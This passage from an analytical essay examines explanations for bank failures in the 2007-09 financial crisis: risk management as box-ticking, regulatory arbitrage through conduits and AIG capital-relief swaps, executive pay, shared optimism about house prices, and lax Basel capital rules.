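This depends on the officer having little time and on her superiors judging her mainly by her files. If the chief risk officer asked her every week which desk worried her most, she would have a reason to find out, even if the forms stayed the same.

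### Risk appetite and the boundary of the firm

Under ERM, a firm decides how much risk it is willing to bear (its risk appetite) and sets limits to match. It then measures its exposures and takes corrective action when they exceed the limits. Eight to Late compares this to a thermostat. When such a system fails, people tend to blame poor implementation or office politics and rarely question the design.

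Power thought that a single risk appetite for a whole organisation was too simple. Most firms prefer to state it as a number, but people in a bank want different amounts of risk, and the number hides their disagreement. The head of the mortgage desk and the treasurer who has to find its overnight funding might both accept a rule that the bank's annual losses should not exceed £200m in 99 years out of 100, but still disagree about whether the desk was safe. Power wanted firms to work out their appetite through continuing argument about ethics and incentives as well as capital.

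He also objected that ERM stops at the boundary of the firm. Each firm builds controls into its own departments, but the mortgage desk's greatest danger comes from other firms. Its lenders have risk limits too, and in a bad week those limits may lead many of them to withdraw funding at the same time. A limit based only on the bank's own position can miss this, much as VaR missed the danger of many banks selling together.

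Power pointed to business continuity management as a possible model for something better. This is the planning that keeps an organisation running after a fire, computer failure or other disaster, and it requires specialists from different fields to act collectively. For the mortgage desk, planners might start with a morning when no lender renews its loans to the bank, then work out which payments the bank would miss, what it could sell and who else would be selling. They could ask whether the bank would survive such a morning without first estimating its probability.

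A bank can file a continuity plan and forget about it, so a shift to continuity management would not by itself stop firms from producing risk documents mainly for auditors. Power claimed only that continuity management "may provide clues" to how firms could rebuild risk management.

Power made a related argument in *The End of Enterprise Risk Management*, a paper he wrote with David Martin, the chief risk officer of the investment manager AllianceBernstein. According to the trade report *Enterprise risk management 'doesn't work'*, they argued that ERM could create additional operational risk, and that the problem was the model itself, not how firms had implemented it. They defined ERM as purely quantitative, and described its ideal as a risk officer who controls every risk from one dashboard. Their criticism therefore applies much less to a bank whose risk officers also argue with traders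 and work through scenarios.

### Power's evidence

Power argued mainly from the design of risk frameworks and from what sensible people would do under them, and he cited little direct observation of bankers. His 2004 lecture opened with what he called "impressionistic" observations, made while clearing out 20 years of accountancy magazines.

He made his argument about blame before the crisis, so he could not have fitted it to the banks that failed. But his worry in 2004 was that professionals would stop giving useful opinions. He did not predict that banks would run out of capital or cash, so their failure supports him at most indirectly. His claim that audit trails give firms false security comes from his 2009 essay, which he wrote to help explain the crisis, so the crisis is not an independent test of that claim. Walker's remark about boards and compliance also fits the argument, but Walker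 gave no example.

Critics had raised a similar problem with Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997), and he discussed their objections in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024). They thought he focused too much on Britain and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning he picked cases where the effect he wanted to explain had already occurred. Such cases can show that auditing sometimes displaces real work, but not how often. The critics also complained that he had no theory of how the effect persists.

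Power answered with a model, set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), in which audit trails help create the conditions for more audit trails. In the model, auditing can also add value. This weakens any general claim that paperwork replaced judgment in banks, since the effect of a bank's records can only be found by looking inside that bank. Some researchers have studied risk managers at work, and Power took part in a 2013 study of risk culture in financial firms. In *Artefacts of risk management*, a review of a 2016 collection of field studies, he wrote that practitioners sometimes resist the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes give in to it.

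### What risk managers said after the crisis

Simon Ashby had based his criticism of the Turner Review on studies of earlier disasters. His later paper, *The 2007-09 Financial Crisis* (Ashby, 2010), reported 20 confidential interviews with senior risk professionals, including chief risk officers, directors and consultants. He worked from seven questions but let the conversations go beyond them, and he recorded all but one interview. None of the questions asked whether compliance had displaced judgment before the crisis, so interviewees who raised the subject were probably not just agreeing with a suggestion.

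Several of them described something like what Power meant. A head of operational risk at a banking and insurance group thought people had focused on whether reports existed and were on time, and had neglected basic questions about what the reports meant. A consultant described the substitution almost explicitly, saying that people talked about the process instead of the risk: "They assume the process is going to protect them". But the consultant was generalising about "a lot of organisations", not describing a particular bank.

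An insurer's chief risk officer compared regulated risk management to sitting in a room full of green, amber and red lights. People react to the lights, he said, but the lights track only risks that somebody has already identified. Ashby concluded that in some cases firms had collected data to satisfy the capital rules, mostly Basel II, rather than to help managers make decisions. He also saw a real possibility that regulators' emphasis on capital had encouraged firms to neglect risk management, because they could take more risk as long as they held enough capital.

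The most direct testimony about conduct came from a non-executive director who recalled watching FSA supervisors of large financial groups complete an ARROW assessment. He said they knew beforehand that the overall score should come out as medium-high and filled in three pages of boxes "like Sudoku" to get there. The supervisors cannot have learned much from the score, but it might have reassured someone who later read it without knowing how they had produced it.

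Some of the interviews count against Power's argument because they describe outside scrutiny encouraging judgment. One consultant had seen a bank's external auditors formally tell the bank to stop collecting data and start analysing it. The finance director of a mutual insurer said that new capital rules had made his firm estimate how likely its scenarios were, and that some turned out to be more likely than it had thought.

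The interviews suggest another reason a risk officer might keep quiet. The chief risk officer of a building society that had become a bank described a sales-driven culture in which risk staff had no incentive to challenge anyone, and there were stories of heavy penalties for those who did. Even if no auditor ever looked at her files, the officer with one free afternoon might avoid the mortgage desk because its head could damage her career. Researchers cannot easily separate this explanation from Power's using interviews about what people failed to say.

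Power thought that firms following ERM properly could still be in danger, but Ashby thought that many had followed good practice badly. None of Ashby's interviewees thought that risk management as such had failed. They blamed its implementation, including weak stress tests, too much trust in models and badly designed risk limits. Ashby identified six kinds of underlying cause and judged culture, communication and the capital regime more important than pay, complexity and competition.

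His sample gives some reason for caution. Risk professionals are unlikely to conclude that their profession is misconceived, and they were explaining the crisis after it had happened. Seven of the 20 worked for insurers, which the Basel rules did not cover. A few of the worst-hit institutions refused to take part for legal reasons, although he interviewed people from some others that were badly hit. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people in the industry recognised the problem, but they offer little evidence of how common it was or whether it caused any bank to fail.

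### Risk functions that start arguments

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Anette Mikes of HEC Lausanne defended risk management against its critics in general, without naming Power. In *Risk Management* (2016), they argued that a good risk function forces people into "intrusive" discussions they would otherwise avoid. Their seven case studies covered four financial businesses, including Goldman Sachs, as well as the toy maker LEGO, the Canadian electricity company Hydro One and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

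In the 1990s the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had much the same problem that Power described. Its risk staff concentrated on quality-control checklists and missed errors that had built up in separate departments. In 1999 the laboratory lost a Mars orbiter because some calculations were in English units instead of metric ones. Afterwards it hired an experienced engineer, Gentry Lee, to run a new system in which experts challenged each project team about what could go wrong. The experts could influence whether a mission went ahead and how much time and money it kept in reserve.

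At Hydro One the chief risk officer had no power to make such decisions. He ran workshops throughout the year and met each senior executive twice a year to discuss risks, and managers used the results to decide where to spend money. The workshops produced risk maps that an auditor could inspect, but the maps recorded discussions that had already taken place, and producing them did not displace the harder work of judging risks.

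The financial firms dealt with the competing demands by dividing the work. A central team handled compliance and independent oversight, while other risk managers sat with the business and advised on its exposures day to day. In the mortgage example, one person would complete the limit check and another would have time to argue with the desk. The division would help only if the bank rewarded the second person for arguing.

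Goldman Sachs is the clearest case of people overruling a risk measure. When its losses exceeded its VaR models' predictions far too often, it stopped relying on the models and watched daily market valuations of its subprime holdings instead. Its financial controllers, rather than its traders, had the final say on those valuations. But Kaplan and Mikes learned this by interviewing Goldman's chief risk officer and chief accounting officer in 2010, and both executives had an interest in presenting the bank's practices favorably.

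Kaplan and Mikes also chose their cases from organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had top management's active support. Such cases can refute the claim that formal risk management always turns into paperwork, but they cannot show that it rarely does. Power's critics had complained that he picked cases where auditing had gone wrong, and Kaplan and Mikes's selection has the opposite bias. They accepted that academic studies had not yet confirmed whether risk management adds value, and criticised consultants' surveys for counting risk departments and tools without measuring their quality. They also thought the search for universal rules was dubious at best, a view close to Power's.

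They also doubted that discussion would be enough. In the disasters they had studied, early warnings usually reached people who could have acted, and the harder problem was getting them to act. Before NASA lost the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, decision-makers received ambiguous but important information about the risks, discussed it and did not act, so the failure did not depend on anyone mistaking a completed procedure for safety.

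One bank in the study had nevertheless started out much as Power would have expected. Its chief risk officer said that when he arrived, the risk function was so independent that it was "totally irrelevant". The risk staff wrote up risks after the event and criticised what the business had done. He first asked them where they had been when it happened.

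## The argument that banks knowingly worked around the capital rules

Turner and Power described rules and records that distracted or reassured bankers. On a rival account, bankers understood the capital rules well and arranged their business to need as little capital as possible. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage. A bank restructures a position so that it needs less capital, while the risk stays much the same. This takes skill, and banks employed people who studied the rules closely. A banker who does this is unlikely to think that the rule measures her risk accurately, because she profits from its inaccuracies.

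If most banks behaved this way, bankers were using their judgment to work around the rule, so compliance had not replaced judgment. What they thought about the risk is a separate question.

### Credit in the trading book

The FSA's Turner Review said regulatory arbitrage was part of the reason hard-to-sell securities made from pools of loans had built up in trading books. These securities would have needed more capital in the banking book. The FSA supported changes that would more than triple the capital requirement for some trading books.

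The review attributed the movement partly to arbitrage but did not estimate how much. Banks also dealt in these securities, and a dealer who bought one in June 2007 intending to sell it in July had a proper reason to put it in the trading book. If he still held it in December, he had misjudged the market but had not necessarily exploited the rule.

### How a conduit saved capital

The evidence of intent is better for conduits, which are companies that banks set up to hold loans and securities. A conduit typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and paid for them by selling commercial paper, debt that usually matured within a month. When the paper matured, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which take almost no risk, so the bank guaranteed repayment. In July 2007 conduits owed $1.3tn on this paper, more than the roughly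 $940bn of US Treasury bills outstanding.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explained why banks chose liquidity guarantees over credit guarantees. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid the commercial paper whatever happened to the conduit's assets. Regulators treated this like owning the assets and required full capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid the paper only if the assets were not in default. Regulators took this to cover only the risk that the conduit could not find buyers for new paper, and until 2004 US regulators and most European ones required no capital for it.

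Banks then wrote the definition of default so that it almost never applied in time. Suppose a conduit owns a mortgage bond with the highest credit rating, and the contract counts the bond as in default only when its rating falls below investment grade. House prices drop and the bond loses a fifth of its value. Rating agencies usually give plenty of warning before a downgrade that large, so the paper held by money market funds matures before the bond counts as in default. The funds refuse to buy more, and the bank has to repay them in full and take the loss on the bond, which means its liquidity guarantee has covered credit risk.

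In July 2004 US regulators introduced a charge for these guarantees. The Federal Reserve Board (2004) announced a conversion factor of 10% for eligible guarantees that lasted a year or less. This factor is the share of the guarantee that a bank must treat as if it had made the loans itself. The bank then applies the risk weight of the conduit's assets, according to the rule's text for savings associations in the Federal Register (2004). For a guarantee on $10bn of corporate loans, which have a risk weight of 100%, the calculation is:

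$10bn × 10% × 100% × 8% = $80m

If the bank kept the same loans on its balance sheet, it would need $800m.

This difference determined whether a conduit was worth running. Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, two of the few banks to report their conduit income separately, earned about 0.1% a year on the amounts they had committed, or $10m on $10bn. Acharya and colleagues assumed that shareholders' money costs a bank 5 percentage points a year more than short-term borrowing. The table applies that assumption to each version of the rule.

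| $10bn of corporate loans | Conversion factor | Capital required | Yearly cost of that capital | Income less that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the balance sheet, or in a conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $800m | $40m | −$30m |
| Liquidity guarantee, US rule before 2004 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| Liquidity guarantee, US rule of July 2004 | 10% | $80m | $4m | $6m |
| Liquidity guarantee, Basel II standardised approach | 20% | $160m | $8m | $2m |

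The 5% figure may be too high, since shareholders in a bank with more capital bear less risk and should accept a lower return. But the cost would have to fall to 1.25% for the conduit to break even if the bank held full capital against it. On these figures, the conduit was worth running only because it let the bank hold less capital.

### Enron and the $10m note

US accounting and banking regulators knew about these structures. Enron had used similar vehicles to hide its debts, and after it collapsed in 2001 the US accounting standards board began a review. By the end of 2003 the board had required banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. In July 2004 the bank regulators let banks continue to leave those assets out of risk-weighted assets, requiring capital only for the guarantee. American Banker's *ABCP how eligible is your liquidity* reported that the regulators had proposed a conversion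 factor of 20% while the rule was pending, and warned that one version of the test for eligible assets would probably make many conduits uneconomic.

The US leverage ratio still applied to conduits that stayed on the balance sheet, because it counts total assets. Banks worked around this as well. Under the new accounting standard, whether a conduit stayed on a bank's balance sheet depended on who bore its expected loss, so banks sold outside investors a note that absorbed that loss. Expected losses on highly rated assets were tiny, and by one industry estimate these notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets. A bank with a $10bn conduit could sell a note of about $10m, remove all $10bn from its balance sheet, and still guarantee nearly all of it. Citigroup restructured two large conduits under the new standard and left less than $1bn of their roughly $93bn in assets on its balance sheet.

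A bank had to understand both the accounting standard and the leverage ratio to design that note. The purpose was also public. In 2003 the rating agency Moody's explained in a guide to conduits that a bank could use one to finance its customers without holding additional regulatory capital.

### Which banks used conduits, and who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on all the conduits it rated between 2001 and 2009. At the start of 2007 there were 301 conduits with $1.24tn of paper outstanding. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored 74% of that paper, and liquidity guarantees covered 61%. HBOS ran the largest conduit, Grampian Funding, with $38bn of paper. ABN Amro had $69bn across its conduits, more than twice its tier 1 capital, before RBS bought parts of the bank.

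If banks used conduits to save capital, they should have sponsored fewer where conduits saved none. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. The timing also fits, since the market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and grew again from late 2004, after the regulators had confirmed the exemption. Between September 2004 and July 2007, commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500bn to $900bn. Credit in general also grew rapidly in this period, but the other main types of sponsor, mortgage lenders and structured finance companies, did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees.

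The study also compared 126 large banks in the United States and Europe from 2000 to 2006. On average, a bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper was equal to 25% of its equity. When a bank's leverage ratio was one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) higher, this figure was about 10 percentage points lower. Liquidity-guaranteed paper had no statistically significant relation to the tier 1 capital ratio, as one would expect if banks used conduits to keep that ratio steady. The leverage ratio also had no significant relation to credit-guaranteed paper, which saved no capital.

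Some of the relation with leverage could come from how the study measured conduit use. It divided a bank's conduit paper by the bank's equity, which is also the numerator of the leverage ratio. If a bank's equity shrinks, its conduit figure rises and its leverage ratio falls, even if it has set up nothing new. But the same arithmetic would affect credit-guaranteed paper, where the relation did not appear. The relation also held, though more weakly, when the study used the previous year's leverage ratio.

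In their discussion paper, Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits, but in the journal version they called it "an important motive". The more cautious wording is easier to defend, because banks also used conduits to finance customers and to borrow cheaply from money market funds.

The run on conduits began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. By December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833bn.

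Money market funds and other outside investors lost very little. Conduits repaid 97.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007, and no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008. The sponsoring banks bore almost all the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68bn to $204bn. They assumed losses of 5% and 15% on the assets of all conduits because most sponsors did not publish actual figures. In the $10bn example, a 5% loss would cost the bank $500m, against $80m of required capital.

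Conduits alone cannot explain why the largest British banks failed. If the 30 biggest sponsors had needed full capital for their conduits, they would have had to raise another $69bn, or 6% of their tier 1 capital. The share was 8% for HBOS and under 2% for RBS (excluding ABN Amro). A few smaller banks were much more exposed. Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank, would have needed additional capital equal to 80% of its tier 1 capital, and it needed a rescue eight days after the run began.

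### Knowing the rule and knowing the risk

All this is strong evidence that banks knew how the rules treated conduits. It is much weaker evidence that they knew conduits were dangerous.

A bank earning $10m a year from the conduit would need 50 years to make up for one loss of $500m. A banker who thought such a loss was likely within a decade would have had no reason to set up the conduit for the bank's benefit. He might have done it anyway if he expected to collect his bonus and move on, or if he expected the government to rescue the bank. Otherwise he must have thought the loss extremely unlikely, either because he examined the assets and misjudged them or because he relied on the credit rating without examining them.

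Investors seem to have been equally unconcerned. From January to July 2007, the shares of banks with large conduits did not perform significantly worse than those of other banks. In the three days around 9 August, the shares of a bank whose conduits had issued paper equal to its equity fell by about 1.1 percentage points more than those of a bank with no conduits. Investors may not have known about the guarantees, or they may have thought the banks would never have to pay.

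### The swaps that AIG sold for capital relief

A bank can also work around a capital rule because it has judged correctly that the rule demands too much. The American insurer AIG had a large business selling such banks credit default swaps, in which the seller receives a regular fee and covers losses if borrowers fail to repay. At the end of 2007 AIG had sold $379bn of these swaps to banks, mostly in Europe, that wanted to reduce their capital requirements. The swaps covered $230bn of corporate loans and $149bn of mortgages. The amounts come from Habayeb's *Regulatory Capital Transactions* (2008), a confidential memo by an AIG finance executive.

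On average, AIG had to pay on the corporate loans only after a portfolio had lost about 25% of its value. Suppose a bank has $10bn of corporate loans and AIG covers losses beyond the first $2.5bn. Basel I required capital of 8% on the remaining $7.5bn, or $600m, however unlikely it was that losses would get that far. But if the bank bought protection from a regulated institution, it could use that institution's lower risk weight instead. AIG therefore sold the swaps through its European banking subsidiary, Banque AIG. With a risk weight of 20%, the bank's capital requirement on the $7.5bn would fall by $480m to $120m. In December 2007 AIG charged the German lender Hypo Real Estate a fee of 0.3% a year, which on $7.5bn would be $22.5m a year.

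Habayeb argued that the banks wanted capital relief, not protection against losses. AIG negotiated its fees instead of setting them by the market price of credit risk, and banks paid more when they were under more pressure to find regulatory capital. A BNP Paribas employee who had structured two of the swaps told AIG in February 2008 that capital relief had always been their purpose. Banks cancelled about $54bn of swaps in the first two months of 2008. The market price of protection had risen sharply by then, so a bank worried about its borrowers would have kept a swap it had bought cheaply. One of the cancelled swaps covered a portfolio in which 5.1% of the loans had defaulted.

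Habayeb made this argument to defend AIG's decision not to record a loss on the swaps, and his case depended on banks cancelling them soon. He may therefore have oversimplified the banks' motives, but the cancellations would be hard to explain if the banks had mainly wanted protection.

The banks also seem to have been right about the loans. The capital-relief swaps had made up most of AIG's swap book, which peaked at $527bn. But the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the US government's financial rescues, found that 99% of the valuation losses on AIG's swaps in 2007 and 2008 came from its other two portfolios. In the worse of the two, AIG had insured securities backed by US mortgages and other loans. Basel I had required banks to hold capital against a remote risk, and they had paid AIG to remove the requirement.

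But the banks had come to depend on AIG. If it failed, many of them would lose their capital relief at once, when they could hardly raise new money. The Royal Gazette, citing the panel's findings, reported that if the US government had let AIG fail in September 2008, ABN Amro might have had to raise $3.5bn and Danske Bank would have lost up to $2.1bn of relief. A former US bank examiner told the paper that the arrangement was "AIG lending out its credit rating so institutions could hold less real capital".

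BNP Paribas had seen at least part of this danger. As its exposure to AIG grew, it required AIG to post collateral on new swaps, and in February 2008 it called for $51m on one and $69m on another. The employee who had structured both deals for capital relief told AIG that he was not familiar with these calls, which a computer system generated automatically.

### Capital relief from internal models

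Banks cancelled swaps in early 2008 because they expected Basel II to give them the same relief without a fee. In January, Barclays and Deutsche Bank cancelled some swaps they had bought in the last quarter of 2007. Basel II required little capital for a layer of loans that losses were unlikely to reach, provided the supervisor had approved the bank's model. Regulators had expected models to reduce capital requirements, so they limited how fast requirements could fall. A bank's requirement typically could not go below 95% of the Basel I figure in the first year after approval, 90% in the second and 85% in the third.

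A lower capital requirement might be correct, as it probably was for the loans that AIG had covered. But the internal-ratings approach also let a bank reduce its requirement by changing an estimate, without selling a loan or paying an insurer. Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 companies and the true probability of default is 1% a year, so it should expect ten defaults a year. It reports 0.5%, which implies five. Even if the companies defaulted independently, there would be five or fewer defaults in about 7% of years. Companies tend to prosper together, so a result this low is much more likely in a boom. A supervisor who sees five defaults cannot tell whether the bank's estimate is accurate, too low because of an honest mistake, or deliberately low.

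Most banks were approved to use their own risk estimates too late for low estimates to have reduced their capital during the boom. Under Basel I, banks had paid AIG for capital relief, so someone at least had to ask what the relief was worth.

### When one desk games the ratio and the board reads it

People in a bank who work around a rule may mislead others there who rely on it. Suppose a bank has $10bn of capital and $100bn of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 10%. A team then puts $20bn of corporate loans into a conduit with a liquidity guarantee. At a conversion factor of 10%, risk-weighted assets rise by $2bn and the ratio falls to 9.8%. Holding the same loans on the balance sheet would have cut the ratio to 8.3%.

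The team knows why the capital ratio hardly moved. A director who sees 9.8% in a quarterly report may not, and may conclude that the bank is about as safe as before. She would then be treating compliance as evidence of safety, a mistake made possible by how well her colleagues understood the rule. Arbitrage makes that mistake more dangerous here, because the ratio is least informative about the bank when skilled people are working hardest to improve it.

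The figures for the 126 banks are consistent with this. Their total assets rose from 1.8 times their risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006. At those multiples, a bank that kept a tier 1 ratio of 8% would have seen its tier 1 capital fall from 4.4% of total assets to 3.6%. But some of the rise could have come from banks buying assets that really were safer, such as well-secured mortgages. Acharya and colleagues linked the weak relation between conduits and the tier 1 ratio to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control.

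Turner also connected arbitrage with misplaced confidence. In his account, the flaws in VaR distorted banks' assessment of risk more as hard-to-sell credit moved into trading books. If so, a trader who put a security in the trading book to save capital also put it where the bank's main risk measure was least reliable, which left everyone who read the VaR report worse informed.

Directors may have known that their banks were working around the capital rules. Citigroup described the restructuring of its conduits in its annual filings, and BNP Paribas told AIG that the swaps were an important part of managing its regulatory capital. A board that had approved such a policy would know that the capital ratio made the bank look safer than it was. Walker's remark about boards that wanted to meet the capital rules while borrowing as much as possible would describe that board well, but it would be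 wrong to say that the board had substituted compliance for risk judgment.

Even a director who knew all about the conduits could have made the substitution in another way. US regulators had spent years deciding on a conversion factor of 10%, so she might reasonably have supposed that they had studied liquidity guarantees and found them about a tenth as risky as a loan. But the regulators regarded such a guarantee as mainly a promise to provide cash, and banks had drafted the contracts so that the guarantees also covered bad loans.

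## The argument that pay, shared beliefs and lax rules explain the failures

Banks could have failed even if nobody had mistaken compliance for safety or worked around the capital rules. Their bonus schemes may have rewarded dangerous positions. People inside and outside the banks may have believed that house prices would not fall far. Or the rules may have required so little capital that a bank could obey them all, examine its risks carefully and still not survive a bad year. These explanations could all be true, and each could account for some of what Turner and Walker blamed on reliance on rules.

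### Bonuses on profits that later disappeared

The FSA's Turner Review traced one bad incentive to the way banks valued their trading assets. Banks recorded these assets at market prices and counted any rise as profit, even if they had not sold the assets. When prices rose to irrational levels, reported profits rose with them. Turner thought a significant part of the trading profits recorded before the crisis was illusory, but banks had based bonuses on those profits, which encouraged traders and managers to take more risk.

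Suppose a trading desk holds £1,000m of mortgage securities chosen by its traders, who receive 10% of any yearly profit. In the first year the securities rise in value to £1,040m, so the desk reports a profit of £40m and the traders receive £4m. In the second year the securities fall to £900m. The traders get no bonus that year, but they keep the £4m. Over the two years the bank has lost £100m on the securities and paid the traders £4m in bonuses.

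A trader on such a contract gains from holding the securities whether or not he thinks they are overpriced, so he doesn't need reassurance from a capital ratio or a satisfied supervisor. If he cynically holds securities he thinks are overpriced, he has judged the risk correctly and left the bank to bear it.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call a version of this argument the managerial incentives hypothesis, which holds that pay schemes led bank executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. They quote a study of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, which concluded that this possibility should be taken seriously.

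### What chief executives stood to lose

If bad incentives at the top caused the losses, banks should have done worst where chief executives had large cash bonuses and little of their own money in the bank's shares. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on 95 American banks. It compared each chief executive's pay and shareholdings at the end of 2006 with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

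The chief executives had a lot to lose. Their median holding of shares and options was worth $35.6m, and the median ratio of holdings to annual pay was about eight. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held over $1bn and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers over $900m.

Banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executive had more money tied to the share price. The study calculated how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. When this figure was one standard deviation higher, the bank's share return during the crisis was about 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity was also lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no significant relation to share returns. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary seemed to do worse at first, but this relation disappeared once the study controlled for the bank's size and its ratio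 of book value to market value. Stock options had no significant harmful effect either.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that more than three-quarters of chief executives reported no share sales in 2007 and 2008, and they found no record of any hedging against a fall in the price. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5m on their shares, although the median loss was only $5.1m. Executives who knew that their banks were heading for disaster would probably have sold or hedged their shares.

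This is good evidence against the idea that chief executives knowingly ruined their banks for a bonus, but much of the pay explanation could still be true. The study covered chief executives and the next four best-paid executives, while Turner's argument applies most naturally to traders. Comparing banks also cannot reveal the effect of an incentive that was equally strong at all of them. Some executives had already taken out a lot of money through earlier bonuses and share sales, so they could still be rich after a large paper loss in 2008.

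Shareholders' interests are also an imperfect standard, because shareholders do not bear the full cost of a bank's failure. A chief executive with a large shareholding might therefore take more risk than the public would want, and do so on the shareholders' behalf. Banks whose executives held larger stakes tended to have lower returns, which fits this account. Fahlenbrach and Stulz preferred the simpler explanation that these executives took risks that looked profitable to shareholders at the time and turned out badly.

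On that reading the executives were sincerely wrong. A healthy capital ratio could have falsely reassured them, so the study doesn't count against the compliance explanation. But they could also have shared a mistaken belief that nearly everybody held.

### What securitisation managers did with their own homes

Bankers who packaged mortgages into securities were well placed to notice that the housing market was in trouble. Their behaviour at work is a poor guide to what they thought, because they earned money by selling the securities whether or not they saw the trouble. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked instead at the homes these bankers bought and sold for themselves.

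The study sampled 400people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the American securitisation industry's main conference in early 2006. It compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The study used public records to identify every home each person had owned between 2000 and 2010.

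A manager who expected a crash might have sold a home in 2004–2006. If he couldn't predict when the crash would come, or didn't want to move his family, he could at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
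| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers did neither, and in 2005, close to the peak, they bought considerably more than the analysts did, even after the study adjusted for age and the number of homes each person already owned. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. In 2004–2005, the gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further, than around New York.

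The managers timed their home purchases and sales badly. Compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, this trading reduced their returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trading did. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who bought such securities for investors. If the sellers had known they were passing on bad assets, they would probably have done better than the buyers.

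The managers sold slightly more homes than the other groups from 2007, but the difference came mainly from people who had lost their jobs, so it may not reflect foresight. Higher pay could also explain some of the buying, since the managers' average reported income rose by over a third in the boom. Cheng and colleagues therefore checked whether the managers had bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, as people would if they expected the boom to end. They found no sign of this, though the income data were noisy.

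The managers' home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of the subprime loans in their securities, because the managers were not subprime borrowers. A manager could have bought a house in Connecticut while believing that poorer borrowers elsewhere would default in large numbers. The study also had no data on whether the managers had bet against housing in other ways, such as by selling housebuilders' shares short, although that would have been an expensive and imperfect hedge.

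It also doesn't explain where the optimism came from. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives can distort what people believe, so a manager whose bonus depended on rising house prices may have convinced himself that they would rise. In that case, the pay explanation would be partly right.

These purchases help test the compliance explanation because no capital rule applied to them. Managers were confident about buying second homes without a supervisor's approval or a regulatory ratio to rely on. Much of the confidence inside banks may have had the same source, and might have existed even without the Basel rules.

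### Beliefs outside the mortgage business

The belief in safe house prices was one of several that banks and investors shared. According to the FSA, many institutions thought it safe to hold long-term assets with short-term funding because they could sell the assets quickly if they needed cash. This proved wrong in mid-2007, when many tried to sell at once. Bank share prices also gave no warning, and Turner thought they strengthened managers' conviction that aggressive growth was creating value.

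The belief that banks shared explains why so many of them made the same mistake at once, but it explains less well why they fared so differently. If everyone expected house prices to hold, there must be another reason why some banks lent less or kept more cash.

### Rules that required too little

The effective Basel minimum for core capital, 2% of risk-weighted assets, was a negotiated compromise. The FSA wrote that the minimum rested on no clear theory of how much capital was best. Such a theory would weigh the harm from bank failures against how much more borrowers might pay if banks held more capital. The FSA was only beginning to study that trade-off itself in 2009, two decades after Basel I.

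Turner sketched a stricter regime, with core capital of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets at all times and another 2–3% at the top of a boom. A bank with £100bn of risk-weighted assets would have needed £6bn to £7bn of core capital in 2006, against £2bn under the rules then in force. With losses of £5bn, it would have survived under Turner's regime but failed under the existing rules, even if its directors had made the same decisions.

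But the FSA noted that almost all major international banks had capital ratios well above the minimum. In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, tier 1 ratios at the end of 2006 averaged 9.7%, and the lowest was 5.73%, when the minimum was 4%. The low minimum cannot by itself explain failures at banks that held much more capital.

The explanation is stronger if it includes how the rules measured risk and capital, as well as the minimum ratio they set. Light capital requirements for trading books made a bank's ratio look high, so even a comfortable margin above the minimum could offer little protection. Turner similarly thought that Basel II might have helped avoid some of the problems if it had been in place for the previous ten years, because, unlike Basel I, it could require more capital for mortgages with small deposits.

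This is slightly at odds with his complaint that preparing for Basel II had taken attention away from liquidity and trading. Both could be true, since a better rule can take years of work to introduce. But his counterfactual is weaker than it sounds, because regulators did not intend Basel II to raise total capital, and default estimates from boom years would have given even risky mortgages a low risk weight.

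Weak rules also made it dangerous to treat compliance as evidence of safety. If the rules had required enough capital to survive a severe crisis, a board that did so would usually have been right. But a weak rule only permits a bank to take a large risk and doesn't explain why the bank took it. The reason could be bonuses, optimism, or that the bank stopped discussing the risk once it had met the rule.

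### Supervision in four countries

Turner compared supervision in the United States, the UK, Spain and Canada, and found no clear correlation between its style and its success. Countries whose supervisors worked differently from the FSA should have done better if the British failures were caused by its habit of checking banks' systems and leaving decisions to their boards.

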